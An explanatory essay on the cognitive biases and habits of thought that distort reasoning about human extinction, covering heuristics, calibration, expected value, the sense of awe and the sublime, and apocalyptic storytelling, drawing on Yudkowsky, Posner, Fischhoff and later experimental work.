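# Common errors in reasoning about the end of the world

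## What counts as a departure from analytical thinking

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity could never recover. A collapse that people survive still counts if it is permanent, just as a fire can close a shop for good even if the owner is unhurt. Quist's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* recounts the eight such risks that the journalist Bryan Walsh covered in his book *End Times* (2019): asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, bioterrorism, artificial intelligence and hostile aliens.

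Analytical thinking about a risk means stating what could happen, how likely it is, how bad it would be and what could change it, and revising each answer as evidence comes in. Few people do this for long, about anything. Mostly they use heuristics, mental shortcuts that give quick answers that are often good enough. For example, someone asked whether more English words start with R or have R as their third letter will probably try to think of some. "Rope" comes to mind faster than "park", so they answer that more words start with R, when in fact more have R as their third letter. The heuristic is to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published this result in 1973, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used it to introduce the subject in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008).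 The resulting error is a bias, which means it is systematic and goes in a predictable direction when measured against a stated standard, here a count of words. Even very inaccurate guesses are unbiased if they scatter evenly above and below the truth.

Psychologists often place these shortcuts on one side of a wider divide, between fast intuitive thinking and slow deliberate thinking. A driver brakes without deciding to when the car in front stops, but has to work through the figures to compare two mortgages. Some evidence for the divide comes from work by Finucane and colleagues, which Yudkowsky describes. They found that people tend to rate a technology as either good all round, with high benefits and low risks, or bad all round, and that time pressure made this tendency much stronger. Slow thinking can also go wrong, as when someone carefully builds a case for a conclusion they already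 wanted.

### The standards

Calling something an error requires a standard that it fails. Four standards recur in this field, and their requirements are quite different.

Coherence is the weakest standard. It requires only that a person's probabilities be consistent with each other. The chance that an event happens and the chance that it does not must sum to one, for example, and rain with thunder cannot be more likely than rain. A coherent person can still be badly wrong. Someone who gives the world a 90% chance of ending this week is coherent as long as they give it a 10% chance of not ending.

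Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. For example, someone might give a lower and an upper limit for yearly egg production in the United States and claim to be 98% sure the true figure lies between them. If they are well calibrated, the truth should fall outside their limits on about two of every hundred such questions. Yudkowsky reports that when Alpert and Raiffa asked their subjects a thousand such questions, the truth fell outside the limits 426 times.

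A third standard concerns how beliefs move. Bayes's rule, the part of probability theory that covers learning from evidence, can be written with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (how likely the evidence is if the claim is true ÷ how likely it is if the claim is false)

Suppose the odds that a kitchen is on fire are 1 to 99, and that the smoke alarm is twenty times as likely to sound when there is a fire as when there isn't. If it sounds, the odds become 20 to 99, or a probability of about 17%. It would be a mistake to stay at 1%, which ignores the alarm, or to jump to 100%, which ignores the possibility that burnt toast set it off.

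These three standards apply to beliefs, whereas expected value applies to choices. It is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A tsunami that kills 250,000 people and comes once a century has an expected toll of 2,500 deaths a year. The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner (2006) insisted in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* that this yearly figure be compared with the yearly cost of sirens and sea walls. An expected toll can look strange next to the actual one. *The Big One* (Parson 2007), a review of Posner's earlier book on catastrophe, gives the expected toll of asteroid impacts as 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, but almost all of that comes from the largest and rarest impacts, so the actual number in an ordinary year is zero.

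### How a small yearly risk adds up

Yearly figures also hide how much danger builds up over a lifetime or a century. Let p be the chance that humanity is destroyed in any one year. The chance of getting through that year is 1 − p. If every year is equally dangerous, the chance of getting through two is (1 − p)², and the chance of getting through a hundred is (1 − p)^100. The chance of not getting through the century is whatever remains:

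1 − (1 − p)^100

| Yearly risk | Risk over a century |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% |
| 1 in 50 | 87% |

Multiplying a tiny annual risk of extinction by a hundred gives nearly the right risk for a century. At 1% a year, this method gives 100%, which is too high because it includes impossible futures in which humanity goes extinct more than once.

The same arithmetic applies to driving. In *Thinking about the indeterminate* (2005), a review of Posner for the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff noted that perhaps 1 car trip in 5 million ends in a fatal accident, while about 1 American in 100 dies in traffic. The two figures agree if a person makes about 50,000 trips in a lifetime, or two a day for about 69 years. A driver who considers each trip separately misses this lifetime risk.

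There is experimental evidence that people misjudge how repeated small chances add up. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) describes a study by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people chose between two bets on drawing marbles from a bag. The first bet paid if all seven draws came up red, from a bag that was 90% red. The second paid if at least one of seven draws came up red, from a bag that was 10% red. People consistently preferred the first bet, which wins 48% of the time, to the second, which wins 52% of the time. The mistake made little difference here, but a century of small yearly risks has the same form as the second bet, which people undervalued.

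The formula assumes that p is known and constant. Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%. Their risk over a century is half of 87%, or about 43%, but applying the formula to their average of 1% a year gives 63%. Surviving for a while would also be evidence for the safer possibility, so they should grow less worried as the years pass. Compounding a yearly guess without accounting for uncertainty about it tends to overstate the total.

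### Mistakes, values and ways of coping

Three colleagues at lunch might read that an engineered virus could kill everyone on Earth, then shrug and go back to eating.

The first colleague believes that no germ can wipe out its hosts, because it would die with them. This is a fair point about natural diseases, and Parson makes it himself, but it does not cover an organism that somebody has altered on purpose, so the belief is mistaken. The second colleague accepts the science. She thinks billions of deaths would be terrible, but she does not count the loss of later generations as a further harm, so she ranks the virus alongside other things that kill a great many people. She holds a different value, which is not an error under any of the four standards. The third accepts the science and the size of the loss. He worried about it for most of a winter, found nothing he could usefully do, and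 coped by no longer reading about it.

The three colleagues outwardly look the same. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether their attitudes would change if the probability, the stakes or the available remedies changed. The first should stop dismissing the risk if he sees good evidence that laboratories can make such a virus. The second should respond to anything that alters the danger to people now alive, but not to a larger estimate of how many people might live in the distant future. The third should take an interest when a remedy appears, such as a vaccine trial that needs volunteers. If he argues that the vaccine could never work before he has read anything about it, his way of coping has begun to produce beliefs, which can be mistaken like any others.

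An attitude that stays the same under all of these changes is suspect, because it seems to have no connection with the danger. Even then the test isn't conclusive, since some religious and moral outlooks would honestly stay the same.

Asking one person whether something irrelevant swayed their judgment works badly, because people often can't tell. In experiments by Wilson and colleagues, which Yudkowsky cites, an irrelevant number shifted subjects' estimates, but the subjects typically denied that it had influenced them. It is safer to give different groups different descriptions of the same danger and compare their answers.

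It can also be unclear whether a belief is mistaken. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove when they would normally have flown, even though driving had the worse record of deaths per mile. Fischhoff was not sure that they were simply letting fear override the statistics. Reasonable people could believe that aviation had entered a new era in which the old record no longer applied, and the flight restrictions of those weeks suggested that officials were uncertain too. Even if the drivers were wrong about the future, they may not have reasoned badly.

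### Where the catalogue came from

Posner's *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) was an early attempt to explain why societies neglect catastrophic risks. Its four cases are asteroid impacts, a particle accelerator accident, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. According to Parson's summary, Posner claimed that all four deserve serious study and get less attention than their severity warrants, and that cost-benefit analysis is useful even with rough numbers and favours doing more. The chapter on neglect sorts its causes into cultural, psychological and economic factors, according to the table of contents on the bookseller Powell's website. In a talk that the research institute Resources for the Future summarised in *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005), Posner partly blamed "imagination cost", saying these hazards are "too weird for most people to take seriously".

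Fischhoff, a psychologist, wrote in his review of Posner's book that its conclusions about psychology often failed to match his own reading of the research, and that Posner seemed to give strong and weak sources equal weight. He suggested that writers from outside the field rank their sources from strongest to weakest: statistical analyses that pool all the research on a question, expert reviews, single experiments, essays by non-scientists, and polemics. Much of the early writing on how people think about extinction would rank near the bottom.

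Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) is better grounded. He takes ten topics from general psychology and asks what each means for someone judging a global risk: availability, hindsight bias, black swans, the conjunction fallacy, confirmation bias, anchoring (with adjustment and contamination), the affect heuristic, scope neglect, calibration and overconfidence, and bystander apathy. He does not cite Posner. The collection also contains the complaint that people worried about carcinogens in food and train crashes while most were "in denial" about the far greater danger of nuclear war.

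In the experiments behind those headings, students guessed at trivia, engineers predicted when an embankment would fail, and doctors diagnosed coughs. None of them were thinking about the end of the world. Yudkowsky wrote that no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk existed yet and that there ought to be one. He did offer an observation, which he labelled anecdotal, that people seem to switch to another way of thinking when the imagined death toll gets large enough. The rest of his argument was an inference that errors common in small matters will also occur in thinking about existential risk.

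That inference would be weaker if people concentrated harder when everything was at stake, as they might. Yudkowsky's answer was that offering people money for correct answers commonly fails to remove these biases, because they do not know how to do better. Later evidence is more encouraging. Roy-Stang and Davies cite a replication of the best-known experiment on one of his ten topics, in which a mild incentive cut the error rate from 58% to 33%, and letting people discuss the problem in groups of three brought it down to 17%. Neither result involves stakes anywhere near extinction, so the inference remains plausible but unproven.

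Later writers lengthened the list. Walsh's version, in Quist's account, adds a lack of empathy for future people and the collective action problem, in which everyone contributes to a harm and nobody takes responsibility for it. The second of these is an odd thing to find among errors of thought, since people can see such a situation perfectly clearly and still have no incentive to act alone. Roy-Stang and Davies went much further. They wrote about the safety of advanced AI, and among their additions are:

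- framing, where the wording of a choice changes what people choose;
- normalcy bias, the expectation that things will go on as usual even when the signs point elsewhere;
- the ostrich effect, or avoiding bad news;
- the illusion of control;
- the bandwagon effect.

They also collected remedies and proposed experiments that others might run. They were reviewing existing work, which they admit is untidy. Researchers have named more than 200 behavioural biases, but some are the same bias under two names, so a longer list does not necessarily mean that anyone has discovered more errors. Researchers also have no settled account of how the biases relate to one another.

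Most of these lists try to explain why people worry too little, but the same biases can also make them worry too much. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) examined the strong form of the precautionary principle, under which regulators must block anything that might cause significant harm. He argued that, taken literally, it rules out every option, because inaction carries risks too. People find it helpful anyway, partly because losses weigh on them more than gains, partly because they wrongly assume nature is benign, and sometimes because one vivid danger comes easily to mind.

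### Are they errors at all?

Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, and others who share his approach, called ecological rationality, object to much of this vocabulary. They hold that a heuristic is good or bad only in relation to the setting where it is used. A rule that fails on a laboratory puzzle may do very well in the conditions people normally meet, and it needs less time and information than a full calculation. Judging frequency by ease of recall works wherever memory is a fair sample of the world. Ignoring one-in-a-million dangers works in almost every setting, because such dangers exist both inside and outside the home and nobody could attend to them all. Posner worried about neglect but held a similar view. Fischhoff quotes him as writing that poor choices about catastrophe do not "show that people are dopes or are irrational"; mental capacity is limited, and people cannot attend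 to everything.

Some of the evidence in Yudkowsky's own chapter fits the objection rather well. In a 2001 study, Ganzach looked at how financial analysts judged stocks. With unfamiliar stocks, they seemed to go by a general good or bad feeling, and rated the good ones as both safer and more profitable, the reverse of what economic theory predicts. With familiar stocks, their ratings matched the theory. Experience with the setting appears to have corrected their judgment.

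People learn which rules of thumb to trust by using them repeatedly and adjusting or dropping them when they fail. They can't do this with human extinction, because nobody would survive to learn from the failure. The rule of ignoring very small chances developed among dangers that kill one person or one village at a time, so its good record there is little evidence that it works for a danger that can strike only once. Even repeated experience isn't always enough. Doctors see many coughs, but when Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead checked physicians' estimates for 1,531 patients, fewer than 20% of the patients given the highest probability of pneumonia, about 88%, had it.

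Gigerenzer's side can reply that if no one can learn a rule of thumb from extinctions, no one can test a calculation against them either. A simple principle, such as never risking a loss one could not recover from, may then be sounder than an elaborate calculation with invented inputs. This seems right, but it leaves coherence and response to evidence intact as standards, because neither requires a record of past extinctions. Calibration can still be checked, but only indirectly, through a forecaster's record on smaller questions that do get answered. The argument weakens expected value the most.

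### Expected value when the stakes are extreme

Posner's treatment of particle accelerators shows the difficulty. Before a new collider started up at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2000, some people feared that it might create a form of matter that converts everything it touches, shrinking the Earth to a ball about 100 metres across. Most physicists thought this extremely unlikely, and later theoretical work strengthened their case. Posner priced the loss at $600 trillion: six billion lives, doubled to allow for people not yet born, at $50,000 each. He assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster each year for ten years and discounted future losses at 3%, which gave an expected loss of about $500 million. His starting estimate was that the collider's benefits exceeded its costs by $400 million, so on these figures it should not run.

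Parson examined the inputs to Posner's calculation. If one uses the upper limit on the risk calculated by a team at CERN, the European laboratory, which was 1 in 500 million a year, the expected loss falls to about $10 million and the collider easily passes the cost-benefit test. But Posner valued each life at $50,000 only after applying a hundredfold cut for deaths with a probability below one in a million, and Parson could find no persuasive reason for that cut. Without it, the collider can fail the test again. Parson expected people to decide such a question by how they felt about prudence and discovery, and to fit the numbers to their decision afterwards.

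The method works better where someone has measured the risk. When Posner wrote, the world was spending about $4 million a year on the asteroid threat. He put the loss from a two-kilometre asteroid at $3 quadrillion, so that spending would match the expected annual loss only if the yearly chance of such an impact were about 1 in 800 million. The estimated chance was about 1 in 250,000, roughly three thousand times higher, and reasonable disagreement over the inputs could not account for the gap. Parson agreed that the world should do more, whether one goes by expected value or gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. He also cautioned that if no available measure would lower a risk, the right amount to spend on lowering it is nothing, however large the expected loss.

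Philosophers raise a deeper complaint that would hold even if every input were exact. If the loss of all future generations counts in full, a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing it can outweigh certain help to millions of living people, so whoever names the largest number wins the argument. Some philosophers accept this, while others cap how much any outcome can count or ignore probabilities below some threshold. The problem with a threshold is that any risk can be divided into parts small enough to fall below it. For example, a 1% chance of extinction this century is about one in five billion per minute.

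## Treating catastrophe as a mystery

Treating catastrophe as a mystery means setting it apart from other subjects, so that ordinary questions about cause, probability and prevention seem out of place. A civil engineer asked whether a dam might fail will soon discuss rainfall, concrete and spillways, but friends asked over dinner whether humanity might go extinct may talk about how small people are in the universe, or whether anyone can really know such things. People with this habit don't necessarily think extinction is impossible or even unlikely, and they may discuss it often and with feeling. But they make no claim about it that evidence could change, so they rarely have estimates that could be well or badly calibrated.

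### A separate magisterium

The best-known description of this habit comes from Yudkowsky. He noted that the largest catastrophes in written history killed tens of millions of people, with 25 to 50 million dying in the influenza of 1918 and 60 million in the Second World War. People seemed to him to enter a "separate magisterium" when they considered much larger numbers, such as 500 million deaths, and especially when they considered human extinction. A magisterium is a teaching authority in the Catholic Church, and the biologist Stephen Jay Gould had used the word to argue that science and religion each have authority over their own questions. In Yudkowsky's account, people who treat extinction this way stop regarding deaths as bad, stop thinking that detailed predictions require expertise, and choose a happy or sad ending according to their taste in stories.

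Yudkowsky explained this as non-extensional reasoning, which means judging the description of an event rather than the event itself, so that rewording changes the judgment. The extension of a phrase is whatever it refers to. "The extinction of humanity" refers to an event that kills everyone in Paris, everyone in Britain, the speaker and the speaker's children. Yet he wrote that people who would take great offence at a proposal to destroy Paris will discuss extinction "with perfect calm". He thought the words caused this calm because people know them from novels, philosophy and prophecy.

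There is good evidence from less extreme cases that people judge descriptions of events. In a 1993 experiment that Yudkowsky recounts, Johnson and colleagues asked business students about to travel to Bangkok how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. On average, one group offered $17.19 to cover the flight home, another offered $13.90 to cover the flights in both directions, and a third offered $7.44 to cover the complete trip. Students offered more than twice as much to insure one flight as to insure a trip that included it, perhaps because the word "flight" made them picture a hijacking.

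Human extinction would include the loss of Paris, so it must be at least as bad as losing Paris alone, unless the deaths of everyone else would be a benefit. However, Yudkowsky's comparison isn't quite fair, because he contrasts a proposal to destroy Paris with a discussion of extinction, and some of the outrage at a proposal is directed at the person making it. Seismologists discuss a great earthquake in Tokyo calmly, and nobody concludes that they don't care about the harm it would do. A better test would tell one group that a virus might kill everyone in Paris and another that it might kill everyone on Earth, then ask both groups the same questions about its causes, its likelihood and how to stop it.

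Yudkowsky offered all this only as anecdote. Researchers have since asked the public whether extinction would be good, bad or neither, but the answers show how people value the loss, and someone can call extinction terrible and still regard it as a mystery. Most of the experimental evidence on the habit is indirect and concerns an emotion that might produce it.

### Awe and the sublime

That emotion is awe. Keltner and Haidt (2003), in *Approaching awe, a moral, spiritual, and aesthetic emotion*, proposed that in every clear case of awe, a person judges that something is vast and that their existing understanding has to change to fit it, which they called a need for accommodation. A child who sees the ocean for the first time may feel awe because nothing in her idea of water has prepared her for it. They added five features that make some experiences of awe more pleasant than others: threat,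 beauty, exceptional ability, virtue and the supernatural. Extinction is vast, threatening and hard to fit into anyone's existing understanding, so their account suggests that thinking about it could produce awe.

Philosophers discussed something similar for centuries and called it the sublime. Clewis's *Awe & Sublimity* traces the idea to a treatise traditionally attributed to a first-century author. Edmund Burke argued in 1757 that the sublime has its source in terror, and that real danger is simply terrible up close but can be delightful at a certain distance. He also thought obscurity was important, because once we know the full extent of a danger, "a great deal of the apprehension vanishes". If Burke was right, people who enjoy the feeling have a motive to leave the danger vague.

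In 1790, Immanuel Kant distinguished two kinds of sublime experience. In the mathematical sublime, a person encounters something too large to imagine all at once, but can still use reason to think of it as a whole. In the dynamical sublime, a person watches something overwhelmingly powerful, such as a hurricane, from a safe place, and finds that it has no power over their moral independence. Kant therefore thought that people could reason about things they could not picture. Astronomers, for example, can calculate the distance to a star without being able to imagine that distance.

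Both philosophers assumed that the spectator was safe. Nobody can watch human extinction from safety, so a person who finds it sublime has probably not counted themselves among the dead. Yudkowsky described the same omission.

Witnesses used similar language about nuclear weapons from the start. Brigadier General Thomas Farrell, who watched the first nuclear test in New Mexico in July 1945, called its effects "magnificent, beautiful, stupendous and terrifying". He wrote that the roar made "puny things" like himself feel blasphemous for tampering with forces reserved to the Almighty. In 1984 the literary critic Frances Ferguson published an essay called "The Nuclear Sublime". This language is dangerous because it makes a bomb sound like a storm, when in fact people designed the bomb, paid for it and decided where to drop it, and other people could have decided differently.

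### Does awe make people see hidden agents?

Awe might also change what people believe about causes. Psychologists use the term agency detection for the tendency to see events as the work of beings with intentions. If awe strengthens this tendency, someone overwhelmed by the thought of a catastrophe might begin to ask what God, fate or nature would mean by it instead of what would cause it.

In *Awe, Uncertainty, and Agency Detection*, Valdesolo and Graham (2014) reported five small studies, of 76 to 120 people each, in which awe seemed to make people more likely to see the work of an agent. In one study, 120 people watched sweeping natural scenery from the BBC series *Planet Earth*, comic footage of animals, or an old news interview. Those who watched the scenery reported stronger belief that supernatural forces control events. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Experiencing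 Awe Increases Belief in the Supernatural*, the effect also appeared with impossible scenes, such as a huge waterfall running through city streets. In another experiment, people who watched awe-inspiring clips were more likely to think that a human had designed a random string of numbers.

Valdesolo and Graham proposed that awe makes people less tolerant of uncertainty, and that belief in a hidden agent relieves the discomfort by supplying an explanation. They pointed out that a scientific explanation might relieve it too, so on this account awe could just as easily lead people to look for one.

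The main finding has not replicated well. In *A series of replication attempts of experimental awe-induction effects*, Graziosi, Chirico and colleagues (2026) repeated the 120-person study with the original clips and 300 people recruited online. They also ran three looser versions. One used similar videos, one asked people to write about a memory of awe, and one used virtual reality to show people rising from the building they were sitting in until they could see the whole Earth. The table gives the average strength of supernatural belief in each group, measured in the 300-person study as belief in supernatural control.

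| Method | People | Awe | Comparison experience | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original clips | 300 | 4.75 | 4.39 | 3.99 |
| Similar clips | 625 | 4.75 | 4.69 | 4.60 |
| Writing about a memory | 570 | 5.30 | 5.32 | 5.50 |
| Virtual reality | 91 | 5.05 | 4.70 | 4.98 |

Only one of these differences was statistically significant. With the original clips, people who saw the scenery scored higher than people who saw the interview, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time if awe had no effect. They did not score significantly higher than people who saw the comic animals, and the test across all three groups was not significant. Some of the same researchers, working with Valdesolo, repeated the study in person with about 300 people on a college campus and found no effect, even compared with the interview. The result with random numbers didn't reappear in the looser versions.

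In all four studies in the table, people reported more awe after the awe-inspiring experience, so the method produced the emotion but not the beliefs. Graziosi and colleagues suggest that a few minutes of video may not be enough. In the looser versions, people also answered a long series of questions in a fixed order, so their awe may have faded before the later ones. People who reported stronger awe tended to score higher on several outcomes, but that could be because people who already believe in God feel more awe when they look at mountains.

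Another problem is that the clips were pleasant. In the 625-person study, the people who watched the scenery reported more positive and less negative emotion than either of the other groups. Negami's University of Waterloo thesis used videos of natural phenomena to compare pleasant and threatening awe in 116 people. Both made people feel smaller than they did without awe, but the threatening kind produced more fear and powerlessness. Powerlessness seems much more likely than wonder to stop someone asking about prevention, but that would need its own experiment. The existing experiments don't justify the claim that awe makes people see hidden agents.

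### Threat and conspiracy

Threat may have this effect even without awe. *Religion and Morality* sets out the usual evolutionary argument. For an early human, mistaking a predator for a tree moving in the wind was a worse error than mistaking a tree for a predator. Natural selection should therefore have favoured people who made the less harmful mistake, even if they made it often. Psychologists call the proposed mechanism a hyperactive agency detection device. If it exists, people facing a frightening event should tend to look for someone who caused it.

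Mao, Zeng and colleagues tested this idea in China in *Why existential threats increase conspiracy beliefs* (2025; *British Journal of Psychology*, February 2026 issue). Their five studies, each with between 198 and 296 participants, used threatening information about the monkeypox virus, genetically modified food, and Japan's release of nuclear waste water into the sea. They found that threat was linked to a stronger belief that a rival or foreign group was conspiring against people like the participants. A readiness to detect agency and illusory pattern perception (seeing patterns in things that have none) statistically accounted for part of the link.

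The "existential" threats in this research were to people's health, and none could have ended humanity. The direction of some of the causation is also unclear, because the researchers varied the threat but only measured people's readiness to see agency. A person who already distrusts Japan might see intention everywhere in a story about Japanese waste water. The Japanese government did decide to release the water, so people were right to see a decision behind it, and only the belief in a secret plot needed further evidence.

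Some other work counts against the proposed mechanism. In *I see moving people*, participants looked for human figures in displays of moving dots. As visual noise increased, they became more likely to miss a figure than to report one that wasn't there. A mechanism prone to false alarms should produce the opposite pattern. Participants' supernatural beliefs also had no direct association with a tendency to report figures. A rival account, which Szymanek (2024) describes as a predictive processing model, holds that perception depends on prior expectations, and it predicts different effects from a feeling of threat.

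These results are compatible with those of Mao and colleagues, because spotting a figure among dots is a different task from deciding who caused an epidemic. Fear might make people much worse at the second task without making them worse at the first. If so, it would misdirect prevention, because someone who believes that enemies invented an epidemic will want to expose them and will have little interest in ventilation or vaccines.

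### The argument from incomprehensibility

So far the habit has looked like a reaction, but some people also defend it with an argument:

1. Human extinction is beyond anyone's comprehension.
2. Nobody can give a probability to something they cannot comprehend.
3. Without a probability, analysis cannot help anyone decide what to do.
4. Therefore, analysing extinction is useless.

Nobody can comprehend extinction if that means feeling the size of the loss. Yudkowsky agreed that the brain cannot multiply one death by six billion. The claim that extinction is incomprehensible is much less true if it means that nobody can understand how extinction might happen, because an asteroid impact involves ordinary physics and an epidemic involves ordinary biology. The argument's persuasiveness comes from a shift between these two meanings. A life insurer can estimate how likely a father is to die this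 year without comprehending what his death would mean to his children.

A better reason to doubt that anyone can give a probability is that some dangers are new. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but nobody has a record of engineered pandemics to count. Any exact figure for such a danger therefore seems untrustworthy. The argument still fails, because it wrongly assumes that analysis is useless without an exact figure.

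People who lack an exact probability can often still give bounds. If there are several ways for humanity to go extinct, the chance that at least one of them happens cannot be smaller than the chance of the likeliest or larger than the sum of them all:

largest of (p₁, p₂, p₃, …) ≤ total risk ≤ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …

Bounds are often enough to make a decision. Suppose a precaution costs c, the loss from a catastrophe is L, and the precaution would remove a fraction r of the risk. By expected value, the precaution is worth buying if the probability of the catastrophe, p, satisfies:

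p > c ÷ (r × L)

Suppose, using invented figures, that experts can agree only that the chance of an engineered pandemic destroying humanity this century is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 30. Let the loss be $600 trillion, the figure Posner used for the particle accelerator. A programme that costs $100 million and removes 1% of the risk is worth buying if the probability is above 1 in 60,000. Every estimate in the experts' range is higher than that, so they can recommend the programme without settling their disagreement. If the programme costs $10 billion, the probability has to be above 1 in 600. That threshold lies inside the range, so the experts need a better estimate before they can recommend it.

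The calculation still needs a value for r, and someone may not know whether a precaution would work at all. That uncertainty is a reason to examine the precaution, and calling extinction incomprehensible doesn't help with that.

Comparing the risks of two plans requires even less information. Suppose two laboratories want to study the same disease, one using a virus that spreads through the air and the other using a weakened strain that cannot spread. We can tell that the second plan is safer without knowing the probability of a pandemic. If it is also as cheap and as informative as the first, it is the better choice.

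Some precautions also work against many dangers at once, so people can choose them without knowing which danger is most likely. Yudkowsky ranked three responses to the threat of an attack using nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. He considered diplomacy with one particular country the least useful, a defence against such an attack from any source better, and making humanity harder to wipe out by any means the best. Food stockpiles are a simple example of the last approach, because they would help people survive failed harvests after an asteroid impact, a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war.

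Someone who concludes that analysis is useless usually goes on doing whatever they did before, which makes sense if the risk is very small and much less sense if it is large. This in effect treats the risk as small enough to ignore, which nobody could justify if nothing could be said about its probability.

### Honest uncertainty and reverence

Analysts use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how likely those outcomes are. People who honestly admit deep uncertainty specify what they don't know and what would help them find out, while people who say that such things are beyond us only admit ignorance. For example, a virologist might say that she can't estimate the chance of a virus killing everyone because it depends on how long people can spread the infection before they fall ill, which nobody has measured.

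Pretending to know is also a mistake. Yudkowsky once claimed a 90% chance that artificial intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2025, most likely in 2018. He later called this "complete gibberish" and could not say where the numbers had come from. Someone who refuses to give a probability may be avoiding this error and thinking more analytically than someone who states it to three decimal places.

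Ignorance can also make inquiry more valuable. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a danger is real. A real danger will cause a loss of 100 unless someone pays 10 for a precaution that stops it completely. Without more information, it is best to pay the 10. If a test could show whether the danger was real, people would pay only when they needed to, for an average cost of 5, so the test is worth up to 5. If the loss and the cost of the precaution both double, the test is worth up to 10. Yudkowsky makes the general point that doubling the stakes doubles the value of information about them. People who argue from incomprehensibility get this backwards, because they take the size of the catastrophe as a reason to stop investigating it.

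Reverence doesn't have to stop people from asking questions. The physicist Enrico Fermi may have felt as much awe as General Farrell did at the nuclear test that Farrell described in religious terms, but he still dropped small pieces of paper as the blast wave passed. They moved about two and a half metres, from which he estimated that the explosion was equivalent to 10,000 tons of TNT. The true figure was at least twice that, but his method gave roughly the right scale within a minute of the explosion.

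Some people may reason better because they are prone to awe. *Can an Atheist Be in Awe of the Universe?*, an article in Scientific American Mind, quotes Valdesolo and Graham as saying that such people "are more comfortable revising existing mental schemas". This describes their general temperament, so it doesn't contradict the claim that a moment of awe makes people less tolerant of uncertainty. It also fits Keltner and Haidt's definition, in which awe creates a need to revise one's understanding. Someone who meets this need by learning how a pandemic spreads is both responding to awe and thinking analytically. People go wrong when they enjoy or endure the feeling without revising their understanding.

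### "Maybe we don't deserve to survive"

Yudkowsky wrote that people who would never dream of hurting a child hear about an existential risk and say that maybe the human species doesn't deserve to survive. He saw this remark as a typical sign of the separate magisterium, and took it to show that the speakers had stopped thinking about real deaths.

That is sometimes unfair. A person might believe that humans cause so much suffering to animals that the world would be better without them. The philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm. He concludes that it would be better if humanity died out by having no more children, but not that anyone should kill existing people. These are carefully considered moral views, not errors of reasoning.

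In other conversations, the remark changes the subject. If someone asks whether a laboratory could make a virus that kills everyone, the answer depends on facts such as how the virus spreads and whether a vaccine would stop it, not on whether people deserve to survive. The word "deserve" also implies that a biological accident would be a punishment, as disasters are in many religious prophecies. Or the speaker may be joking, or may want to end an upsetting conversation, in which case the remark doesn't express a belief.

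One way to find out is to replace "humanity" with particular people. Does the speaker's niece deserve to die, or a baby born this morning in Lagos? A speaker who withdraws the remark at this point was probably responding to an abstract word. Someone with a considered view can answer, perhaps by saying that the baby has done nothing wrong but that humanity as a whole does more harm than good. Another way is to ask whether the view would change if the facts did. A person who objects to animal suffering should think better of human survival if people stopped farming animals. The question probably won't interest someone who only wanted to drop the subject.

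Even a sincere believer in human extinction has reasons to care how it might happen. Dying out over a few centuries because people stopped having children would be very different from dying in a plague. Some plagues would kill most people, causing enormous suffering, without ending the species.

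## Judging dangers by stories of the end of the world

Some people get their beliefs about catastrophe from a story they already know about how the world ends. The story includes a cause, a date (or at least a sense that time is short), a hero to follow and an ending. When a new danger appears in the news, they fit it into the story, often without asking what evidence there is for any of these parts.

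The Book of Revelation describes a mark that people must bear in order to buy or sell, and threatens terrible punishment for anyone who accepts it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some Christians thought that vaccination was this Mark of the Beast. They drew their conclusions about who was behind the vaccine, how near the end was and what a faithful person should do from this story rather than from medical trials. In the UBC Psychology press release *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, the psychologist Matthew Billet said that such beliefs undermined mass vaccination.

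Parts of a story may be true and supported by evidence, but it is a mistake to accept a part because the story wouldn't work without it. The details in a story also tend to make the scenario feel more likely, even though adding a detail can never make it more probable.

### Religious and secular versions

The sociologist James Hughes described the most common story of this kind in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (2008). He called it "millennialism", the expectation that the present world will perish and a perfect one will replace it, usually with a redeemer who defeats the wicked. Medieval French peasants left their fields to follow men who seemed to be new John the Baptists, and Chinese peasants followed rebels who claimed the authority of a coming Buddha. Hughes thought that revolutionary socialism and fascism made similar promises but appealed to science or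 the nation instead of prophecy.

The order of events in the story can affect what believers do. Christians have long disagreed about whether Christ will return before or after a thousand-year age of peace. Those who expect him before it, called premillennialists, often think the world must get worse until he comes, so a famine seems to them to confirm that events are unfolding as expected. Postmillennialists, who expect him after it, have more reason to relieve the famine because they think human effort helps bring about the age of peace.

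Hughes saw the same patterns in modern arguments about technology, where he thought they led people to overestimate or underestimate catastrophic risks and sometimes to give up on reducing them. For example, someone who is sure that technology leads to paradise may regard an engineered virus as a passing obstacle, while someone who is sure that it leads to ruin may take no interest in a vaccine. Hughes was criticizing these movements from within. *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (Cannon, 2008) identifies him as a director of the World Transhumanist Association, which promoted using technology to enhance human beings. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, Hughes traced transhumanism's own hopes back to religious millennialism.

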